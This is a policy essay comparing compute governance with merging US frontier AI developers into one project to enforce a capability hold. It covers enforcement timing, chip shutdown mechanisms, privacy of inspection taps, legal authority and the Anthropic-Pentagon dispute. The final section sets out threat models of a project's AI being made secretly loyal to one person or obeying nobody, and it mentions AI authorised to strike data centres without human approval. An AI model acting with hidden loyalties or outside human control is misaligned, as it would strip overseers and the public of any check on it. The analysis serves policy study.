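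After a merger, competent and honest researchers would still disagree about which projects were mostly about safety. Managers under pressure to show progress could gradually move the boundary, and outside auditors would have no written rule to hold them to. A foreign government would gain nothing from the merger, because it would still be checking systems that somebody else controlled. To convince China that it was only doing alignment research, a merged American project would need the same taps, proofs and inspectors as separate companies, and it would have as much trouble explaining what its experiments were for.

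## Stopping a breach: many licensed developers compared with one project

Finding a forbidden training run is useful only if somebody stops it before it passes the compute limit. The time available depends mostly on the number of chips. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a company secretly starts a run twice that size. On 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed, the whole run would take about two months, but it would pass the limit after 29 days. On a million H100s, it would pass the limit after three days. If the authority acts later than that, the company already has a forbidden model, and somebody has to find and delete every copy of its weights.

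### Where the time goes

Enforcement has four stages: detecting the breach, attributing it to somebody, deciding what to do, and stopping the chips. These are rough guesses of how long each would take within one country:

| Stage | Ten licensed companies | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes to days with inspectors on site; two weeks or more from published reports | Hours if staff report to honest managers; perhaps never if the managers hide it |
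| Attribution | Hours for a declared data center; weeks for rented or hidden chips | Almost none, since there is only one suspect |
| Decision | Hours if one official can order a stop; weeks if a court or several governments must agree first | Hours if the managers want to stop; no limit if they don't |
| Stopping | Minutes to hours, by cutting the power | Minutes to hours, on the managers' order |

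If the merged project's managers want to keep to the hold, the project saves time mainly in identifying who is responsible for a breach and in making decisions that would otherwise go to a court or several governments. The managers can also ask their own staff what the chips are doing, whereas a regulator relies on inspectors and on audits whose errors could hide a large training run.

Attribution means establishing whether the company ordered the run, or whether a customer, a few employees or a hacker used its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller or unknown owners. In a declared data center, the authority can cut the power first and establish who is to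 blame afterward.

Decisions between governments are likely to take longest. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets deadlines for them. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation.

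Even so, the five-day and one-day periods add up to six days before the Council starts deliberating, and 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. The delay matters most for undeclared sites, because declared data centers already have inspectors present, and the owner must switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify.

The time available may also shrink as chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate how long an intelligence explosion would take if the deal in Plan A collapsed. One that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day by 2040.

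### Ways to stop a developer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares enforcement to income tax. When employers withhold tax from wages, they prevent evasion that the tax office would otherwise have to pursue afterwards. Chips that cannot run unlicensed work prevent breaches in the same way, while fines and chip seizures only follow them. Prevention matters more for a hold than for most laws, because no later penalty makes up for a model above the ceiling.

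Several of the readiness ratings below follow Ansari:

| Means | Effect on a run already under way | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and prison sentences | None directly | Ready where a law provides for them |
| Loss of the training license | Makes it illegal to go on | Needs a licensing law |
| Cutting off cloud service | Stops it if the developer rents the chips | In routine use |
| Refusing to supply new chips | Hardly any | In use for exports |
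| Cutting the power | Stops it | Equipment ready; needs legal authority and control of the site |
| Chips that need a renewed license | Stops it when the allowance runs out | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Chips that slow down on command | Makes it take up to five times as long | Tested in simulation |
| Destroying the chips | Stops it | Weapons exist; the arrangements in Plan A don't |

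Fines are easy to impose but probably too small to deter a breach. The EU AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. If the company expects to gain $100 billion by getting ahead, and inspectors catch four out of five offenders, the fine would have to exceed $125 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Prison is a stronger threat because executives can't pass it on to shareholders. Every engineer the company needs would also have a reason to refuse. MIRI's drafters cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorized disclosures with fines and imprisonment.

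Revoking a license would hurt a company that plans to stay in business, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company already training in secret. A cloud provider can end a run within minutes by suspending the account. But the customer may move to a provider in another country, and the largest developers own many of their chips.

For those chips, the simplest method is to cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort once the chips are in monitored facilities, because an operator can shut down a whole site from a single point. They assess only technical feasibility, not resistance from companies and governments. The authority would need someone on site who would obey its order rather than the owner's.

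Chips that need a renewed license would remove that dependence. Each chip would have a limited allowance of computation and would stop when it used this up, unless the authority had sent a new license with a valid cryptographic signature. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each control something the chip needs to work. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another design, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal speed, so a month's training would take more than eight years.

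The allowance would have to be small, because a million H100s with a week's allowance left could still perform 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after the authority decided to cut them off. With a day's allowance left, they could perform 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Whoever issued the licenses could also shut down much of a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. If every government had to agree to a shutdown, the offender could block it. Licenses could instead expire unless every government signed each renewal, but then any one government could shut down all the others by refusing to sign.

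A gentler mechanism slows the chip on command. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, and restricted parts of its fast memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

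An authority might slow a run while the evidence was still ambiguous, since slowing it by mistake would do less damage than shutting it down by mistake. But a run with a month left would still finish in five months. The simulations don't show how well the method would work on training, because they covered only inference, and some restrictions that badly slowed one phase of inference hardly affected another. Ma and Forzani leave open who would send the command.

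Destroying chips is the last resort in both MIRI's agreement and Plan A, but it might not work in time. Forethought warns that a government planning to break the deal could disable the shutdown mechanisms, send troops to defend its data centers, and copy its best model elsewhere just before losing them.

### Ten small risks against one larger one

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the disadvantage of having many developers. Suppose each licensed developer has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious breach that nobody detects in time. With n independent developers,

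chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>

For ten developers, this is about 18 percent a year. Suppose a single project's chance is 5 percent, higher than any one company's because no competitors are watching the project and it has all the chips. If ten companies with a million H100s each merged, the project could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in three days, whereas each company alone would need a month.

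To match the project's 5 percent, each of ten companies would need a chance of a breach of only about 0.5 percent. Three companies would need 1.7 percent each, close to the 2 percent they started with, and thirty would need 0.17 percent. The substitution claim is therefore much easier to defend for a few frontier developers than for the dozens in Plan A. The number of developers may also grow during the hold because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, more actors can break an agreement when a violation requires less compute.

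Real breaches would not be independent. All ten companies would probably face the same inspection methods, so one flaw could let all of them cheat undetected. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the companies learn how to fake the records inspectors rely on, and that each company would then have a 20 percent chance of cheating. The chance of at least one breach rises only from 18 to 22 percent. But the chance of three or more breaches in the same year rises from under 0.1 percent to nearly 2 percent, and an authority that could stop one company might not be able to stop three. A breach could also spread without such a flaw, because a company that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

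On the other hand, separate companies watch one another. They hire each other's staff and notice when a competitor's product improves suspiciously fast. An employee who reports a breach can look for work at another company, whereas a merged project may be the only employer in the field. MIRI's agreement would encourage reporting with anonymous channels, asylum, and a rule that confidentiality contracts can't prevent it. If competitors and whistleblowers exposed three out of every four breaches that inspectors missed, each company's chance of an undetected breach would fall from 2 to 0.5 percent, and the ten together would match the single project. Nobody has data to show whether three out of four is realistic.

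### A company finds a much more efficient method

Suppose a company discovers during the hold how to reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute. The discovery might not break any rules, but if the company uses the method in a run licensed for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it will get a model that would previously have taken 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

A regulator that tested the model during training would probably notice that it was doing far better than forecast, and could stop the run. Deciding what to do about the method is harder. *AI 2040* describes a dispute over a new method in 2031, after a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Everyone hears of it quickly because research is public. American regulators want a ban because testing a model before release is of little use if it can gain new abilities afterward. Chinese regulators disagree, and the two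 countries' leaders shout at each other until both accept a ban.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that this is a contest of power, not a procedure, and that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disagreements. AI Futures Project replied that it would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even its loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a loose arrangement is slow, and unless the method is suspended automatically, the company can keep using it while the leaders argue.

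MIRI's drafters would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, and punish researchers who pursued forbidden ones. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so interviewing many of them is feasible, although nobody can make them forget what they know.

A merged project would handle this case better, because its managers could cancel the work and keep the details within a small team, unless the discovery came from outside the project.

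### A government orders its favored developer to go on

A national regulator can do little if its own government secretly tells one company to exceed the ceiling, because the government can have the training run licensed or tell the inspectors to ignore it. The other companies might find out, and they would have a strong motive to go to the press or the courts. A government with a single national project would face no such complaints and could use all the chips at once. Keeping the companies separate therefore makes this kind of breach somewhat harder, though a determined government could take the other companies' chips.

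Foreign inspectors could detect the run under either arrangement. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Other countries would then not need to prove what the chips were doing if the government expelled the inspectors.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the Executive Council to approve an inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The other could still act alone on credible evidence, with force as a last resort. In the worst case, one nuclear power would be attacking another's data centers. Merging the American companies would not make the decision to use force any easier.

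### The leaders of a single project decide to go on

Suppose the leaders of a merged project decide they can't wait any longer. Many employees would know. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends formal ways for staff to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. But a warning helps only if it reaches somebody who can overrule the leaders. An expert board might refuse to approve the training run, but the leaders would still control the chips and the staff who operate them.

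If the leaders of one licensed company made the same decision, an outside authority could cut the power, and the other nine companies would have strong reason to support it. The equivalent danger for compute governance is that the authority itself abandons the hold, perhaps after an election or heavy lobbying. All ten companies would then start racing again at once, which could be worse than one project continuing alone.

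A merged project would be much safer if an outside party controlled its power supply or issued the licenses for its chips. But it would then rely on compute governance to restrain its own management.

### Evidence and the will to act

Most of these methods require a person to give an order, often on doubtful evidence. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly whether missiles are in the air. The critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that no such signal exists for AI, and that governments would have to rely on experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

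Officials will act on weaker evidence if a mistake costs less. At a rental price of $2 an hour, switching off a million H100s for a day costs about $48 million, which a government could repay after a false alarm. Destroying another country's chips is far more expensive. If the United States broke the deal in Plan A, China could destroy American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own. Forethought observes that the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking would, in this case, keep countries from enforcing the agreement.

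China might not catch up by doing so, since the United States could already have copied its best model elsewhere. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought expects enormous pressure against this, and notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully for looser export controls when far less was at stake. Threats made through compute governance are therefore much more believable against a private company than against a great power.

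Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be allowed to bomb the data centers of a country that breaks the deal, without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm or a hacked sensor could then wreck much of the world economy.

A safer approach is to make stopping the default when nobody decides. If chips needed a new license every day, they would stop if an official hesitated to renew it. Inspectors could do the same without special chips by cutting the power to any large cluster whose owner failed to explain a suspicious job within 24 hours. An official who wanted to protect the company would then have to sign an order to keep the run going.

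## How intrusive each route is

To stop a breach quickly, an authority has to know what goes on inside other people's data centers. How intrusive this is depends on whom the authority watches, what it sees, who else gets the information, and what people may no longer do. A rule that makes Nvidia report every sale reveals little about anyone's private life, while a system that let two governments read chatbot conversations would affect nearly everyone, even if it forbade nothing.

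| | Compute governance | A merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Register factories, admit inspectors, sell only to licensed buyers | Much the same for chips sold outside the project |
| Data-center owners | Declare large clusters, admit inspectors, get permission to move or resell chips | May lose chips to the project; face the same checks on the rest |
| AI companies | Stay independent but reveal their training runs and, under Plan A, most of their research | Lose control of their property, staff and research |
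| Researchers | Answer inspectors' questions and may have to give up some topics | Work for the project under its security rules or leave frontier research |
| Ordinary users | Use models that run in monitored data centers | Depend on one domestic provider for frontier AI |

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how much owners might have to report. Each government would submit a register of its large clusters, with the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Private owners would keep their chips, but somebody with 20 H100s might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already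 do. The rule would affect few hobbyists, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

### Chips and controlled medicines

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to critics who called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026). He compares the rules to American controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs register with the government and admit inspectors. Pharmacies do the same and must also show that they are secure. Plan A would place similar duties on chip factories, companies that buy AI chips, and the data centers that house the chips.

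Alexander argues that drug controls have not turned the United States into a surveillance state, and that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them. Even with the controls, a month's supply of Xanax costs only about $14. He admits that the controls are a great nuisance to doctors and patients, who fill out more forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages.

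Alexander expects Plan A to move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying it is to work there. The estimate is rough. His own guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. He also thinks chips might cost a few percent more. If the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, as he reports, that decline would offset a 5 percent increase in about two months.

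Laptops and phones would remain unregulated at first. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. If production were on course to reach about twice today's level, governments might limit it with tradable permits, or manufacturers might redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s, though better algorithms could make such limits necessary sooner. Buyers might pay a tax but would not need a license.

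Some similar rules already exist. According to Alexander, the Trump administration's January 2026 conditions for selling certain chips to China require chip makers to check who their customers are and to make sure those customers check their own customers. A third-party laboratory must also test the chips' performance. Few of Plan A's critics objected to these rules, perhaps because few had heard of them.

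The comparison works well for making, selling and storing chips, but less well for two other parts of Plan A. The first is the software that would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips. No drug regulator has that power over medicine that patients have already bought. In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers an off switch that shuts down everyone's computing to one that lets its owner cut off selected people and exempt itself.

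Compute governance also involves checking what the chips do. Even drug control exposes some private information, since American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A record of a patient's conversations with an AI could reveal more than that database does, such as why the patient bought the drug.

### The end of new open-weight models

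Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom. Nobody would search people's computers for existing models, but users would gradually lose the ability to run a competitive model on hardware they controlled.

Alexander doubts that banning open-weight models would be a large loss. The newest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give their models away if the price reaches $10 billion. Governments may also ban them before then, since a company can't add safeguards to a model after other people have downloaded it. Plan A is meant to make up for the ban by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so that anyone with enough compute could train a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's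 compute. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish anything.

A hold doesn't require the ban on open weights. An open-weight model below the ceiling doesn't break the hold's rules, although it calls for a larger safety margin. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban. A merged project would be unlikely to publish its weights either, since one reason to merge is to protect them from theft.

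### Whether verification could become surveillance

The blogger 1a3orn raised a more serious objection in the July 2026 critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. In the future Plan A describes, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns. Nearly all of that inference would run in data centers where governments had installed taps to copy the traffic. If governments could read the copied text, spying on almost any activity would be technically trivial. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

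Plan A promises some users zero data retention, meaning AI companies don't store what those users type or what the model answers. 1a3orn considers this protection minimal. The plan caps inference with full zero retention at 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide. Another 100 million could offer a probabilistic version, and 100 billion could offer neither. If companies used all of this capacity, about 99.9 percent of it would have neither protection. The protected share of conversations could be larger, since a short chat with a small model needs little compute, but only comparatively weak models would be available with full zero retention.

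The privacy rules would also be easy to drop. Plan A has an elaborate threat to keep the two governments from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make them respect users' privacy. Another participant in the discussion asked why China would agree to Plan A with zero retention when it could propose the same deal without that rule.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown of AI development. He argued that Plan A would have more frontier companies in more countries, and that the public could see how they trained their models, which would make abuse harder. He was willing to protect a much larger share of inference. He accepted that governments might begin with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought the other plans carried the same risk.

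A commenter added that the American government can in theory already monitor conversations with models on large companies' servers, so Plan A would mainly take away locally run open-weight models. 1a3orn answered that these models protect more people than the few who run them at home, because a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers and start-ups can offer private inference to everyone else. As with encryption, if enough people use private AI, using it doesn't mark someone as suspicious, and others can switch to it when they need to. The commenter hoped that companies in different countries would compete on privacy, but 1a3orn was not reassured by a choice between American, Chinese and European regulators.

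Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A's checks would detect governments that broke the deal but not those that abused it. AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already look into data centers, and that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now.

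That answer suits training code, which the group wants everyone to read, but it is a poor one for conversations that users want to keep private. A government with a permanent connection also differs from one that could obtain access. Investigators can compel an AI company to hand over recorded conversations, but they normally have to give a reason, and the company can challenge them.

Governments are interested in such data. Yank-Jacobs (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyze data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance was part of its dispute with the Pentagon. The data did not come from AI data centers, but a government that wanted to analyze search queries would probably be interested in chatbot conversations too.

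### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspectors don't need readable text from the taps, because fingerprints of the traffic are enough for choosing samples to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes Cankaya's design, in which the operator puts the original data for each sample into an isolated facility. The facility then reports the answer to an agreed question, such as whether an approved model produced the output. The original data never leaves the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to a device that would fingerprint everything entering or leaving a data center.

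Trade secrets are harder to protect when inspectors re-run a job, because the facility needs the developer's code, including the model's design and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that even a facility that reported only yes or no might need new hardware or very strict security to keep the code from leaking. Chips with secure enclaves, which isolate a calculation even from the machine's owner, may eventually help, but Ansari cites an assessment that such detailed checks cannot yet be done without seeing customers' code or data.

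Random sampling exposes very few users. If inspectors check 3,000 conversations out of a billion, the chance that they pick a particular one is three in a million. The archive is a greater risk, because Cankaya's design has the operator store the original data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, which conflicts with zero retention. The fingerprints protect an American user from Chinese inspectors, but they don't stop the American government from demanding the archive. Operators could reduce the risk by letting inspectors draw their sample every day and then deleting the rest.

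Cankaya also wants the system to be flexible, so that governments can change what they check without installing new hardware. This is useful when AI changes quickly, but it supports 1a3orn's worry, because a system that reports only whether a model is approved could later be changed to report what people discuss with it. The privacy technology therefore needs to be backed by laws against new uses, and ideally by an outside body that can inspect the software.

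### What a merged project would take over

Consolidation directly affects fewer people but takes more from them. Owners would lose control of their companies, although the US Constitution would require compensation if the government seized their property. Researchers would have one possible employer in frontier AI, whose managers could read all their work. Trade secrets would pass to former rivals inside the project, though not to the public. A company that mainly feared foreign competitors might prefer consolidation to Plan A, which would give its algorithms to everyone. Compute governance with confidential audits would let companies keep more of their secrets than either.

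A national project would also tend toward secrecy. *America's Superintelligence Project* has separate parts on personnel security and on espionage and counterintelligence, and its public version is partly redacted. Staff could expect background checks and limits on what they published, perhaps after they left too. These measures would help protect the model weights, but outsiders would know less about how the project trained its models.

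Consolidation might also reduce ordinary users' privacy. With several companies, someone who distrusts one can switch to another, and each company can insist on a court order before it hands over customers' records. If a state-owned project were the only domestic provider, the government would already hold the records. A private merged company could still insist on a court order, but its customers would have no other domestic frontier model to switch to.

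If frontier developers were consolidated into one project, the government would still need to check chip makers and large clusters outside it. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her proposed project a division to track other countries' AI progress. A purely domestic merger could spare the project's own data centers some of the inspections that separate companies would face, but under a treaty, foreign inspectors would want to see those data centers too. For an international hold, consolidation would therefore involve most of the intrusions of compute governance, plus the loss of property and choice of employer.

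### How much each rule requires inspectors to see

| Rule | What inspectors need to see | Who gives up the most |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | How many chips run, for how long, and how much data they exchange | Data-center owners |
| Ceiling on tested capability | The model's test results, with access to the model for testers | Developers |
| Limit on research compute | Jobs, code and the purpose of each project | Developers and their staff |
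| Ban on certain research | What researchers work on and share | Researchers, including those at universities |
| Inference only with approved models | Which model produced a sample of answers | Developers and, to some extent, users |
| Ban on certain uses of AI | What people ask and what the model answers | Users |

Inspectors can enforce a training cap without reading conversations, for example by relying on limits to how fast data leaves each rack. But some training caps expose personal information. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could see the training data for medium-sized runs, which might include medical or banking records, so their access would be logged and their disclosures restricted.

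Research limits are more intrusive because some of the evidence is in people's heads. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so interviews and intelligence gathering could reach well beyond the leading companies. It admits that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers and the centralization of chips, and suggests narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. Like AI Futures Project, it also argues that superintelligence without an agreement would concentrate power far more than an agreement would.

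How intrusive inference controls are depends on their purpose. An automated yes-or-no check is enough to confirm that a data center runs only approved models. Detecting whether an approved model is being used for a forbidden purpose, such as designing a weapon, requires a person or machine to interpret the conversation. A capability hold doesn't require a general ban on uses, but it may require inspectors to detect one use, AI research.

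A hold will probably become more intrusive the longer it lasts, because as algorithms improve, the authority must either restrict research or monitor ever smaller clusters. MIRI's drafters chose to restrict research partly because they considered monitoring home computers morally undesirable. A merged project could restrict its own research without sending inspectors to question its staff, but universities, small companies and home users outside the project would still face research restrictions or monitoring.

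## How legitimate each route is

An arrangement for enforcing a hold can be legitimate in some of four senses and not in others. It has lawful authority if the people who run it have the legal power to do what they do. It has consent if the people, companies and countries it binds have agreed to it, directly or through representatives. It is accountable if its decision-makers have to give reasons to somebody who can overrule or replace them. It spreads power and benefit fairly if the hold doesn't leave a few people in control of everyone else, or with most of what AI produces. For example, Congress could pass a valid law merging every American developer, and the project's leaders might still answer to nobody for how they used their AI.

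### What the law would require

Licensing training runs would probably take an act of Congress, and so would most forms of consolidation.

Companies planning to merge must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to sue. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' market shares. Five equal companies score 5 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 2,000, and a single company scores 100<sup>2</sup> = 10,000. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and brings the total above 1,800. A merger of all frontier developers would far exceed both thresholds. A friendly administration could decline to sue, but state attorneys general and injured competitors could still do so.

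One part of the Defense Production Act offers a partial way around this by giving companies that cooperate under a government-approved plan a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the plan's purpose. The provision suits shared research or security better than a full merger. It might also help companies that want to agree among themselves to hold back their products, since such an agreement risks an antitrust suit too. If Congress imposed the limit instead, companies would not face this risk.

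The Act's better-known powers let the government compel companies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government regularly uses the Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The president can also force companies to accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities, as officials did when they rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have rarely used these broader powers since, so their limits are unknown. Rozenshtein expects courts to be more skeptical if the government demands a product that a company doesn't already make. By that reasoning, an order reserving existing chips for a national project would be easier to defend than an order to retrain a model.

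Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, remarks that the Defense Production Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control". But the Act is temporary. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had last extended it through September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing money under the Act in October, though the power to spend money is separate from the power to compel companies.

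None of these powers gives the state ownership of a company. The original 1950 Act let the president requisition equipment and facilities, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.

A president who seized the companies anyway would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against him, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, puts presidential power at its highest when Congress has authorized an action and at its lowest when the president defies Congress. Since Congress let the requisition power lapse, a president's power to seize AI companies by decree would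 probably be near its lowest.

Buying shares is more gradual, but even this may lack a clear legal basis. Lawfare reports that senators asked a Pentagon official which law allowed the department's stakes in companies. He replied that its lawyers had worked on the justification, but he would not say when Congress would get it.

Congress could also authorize a compulsory purchase, which *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an online legal overview, calls the most direct mechanism. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually the market price. If the leading developers were worth $2 trillion together, buying them would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year, and their staff could still resign.

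jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, thinks the current wording of the law matters less than it seems, because a sufficiently alarmed government can rewrite it. There is a precedent. The federal government took over the railroads in 1917 under a wartime statute, compensated the owners, and returned the lines in 1920. Nationalization could therefore be lawful, but it would need more from Congress than a licensing law would, including a great deal of money.

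### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government tried to force a frontier developer to change its terms without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, treating it as essential to national security.

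Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures had taken effect. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. It argued instead that it did not trust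 the company, although it had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after blacklisting it.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by 2 to 1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that balancing the risks of new technology fell within the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that both judges had questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess such a decision. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's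 favor in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had unusually broad support. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil-liberties groups and Catholic theologians filed briefs on its side in the Washington case, as did Rozenshtein, whose reading of the Defense Production Act predates the lawsuit. CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) gives a trade association's reaction. But Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses of critical technology.

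Anthropic warns in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic is objecting to retaliation rather than regulation, and has itself asked Congress for binding rules. The dispute is therefore a weak argument against a licensing law with published grounds for refusal. It is a stronger argument against any arrangement that lets officials act on a broad claim of national security, because one court accepted such a claim that another found baseless. Nationalization would probably meet stronger resistance, since the government would be demanding the whole company rather than two changes to a contract.

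Anthropic won its judgment in California six months after the blacklisting. A company that wrongly lost its license during a hold might wait as long for a ruling, so a licensing law needs a much faster appeal.

### How one project could lead to unchecked rule

The most serious objection to consolidation is that it could put the project's leaders beyond anyone's control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first AGI project could even become a de facto world government. Combined with Forethought's earlier note on merging Western projects, the argument has four premises:

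1. The project's AI is far ahead of everyone else's.
2. The AI obeys whoever governs the project.
3. The lead becomes overwhelming before other countries can respond.
4. Nobody at home can stop the people in charge.

A merger makes a large lead more likely because it removes domestic rivals and pools their chips. A project without competitors also has less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world could fall further behind. A hold makes a large lead less likely while it lasts, because the project has to stay below the ceiling and foreign developers can catch up. But under a ceiling as high as Plan A's, a project that kept its AI to itself would already be enormously powerful, and it might be the first to go past the ceiling when the hold ended.

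Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. Forethought thinks the obvious choice is the project's governing board. Developers could instead train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever can retrain it can remove the refusal or make the AI secretly loyal to one person. With only one project, fewer outside experts could detect such changes. If the AI obeys nobody, the leaders don't gain unchecked power, but the outcome is no better than if they did.

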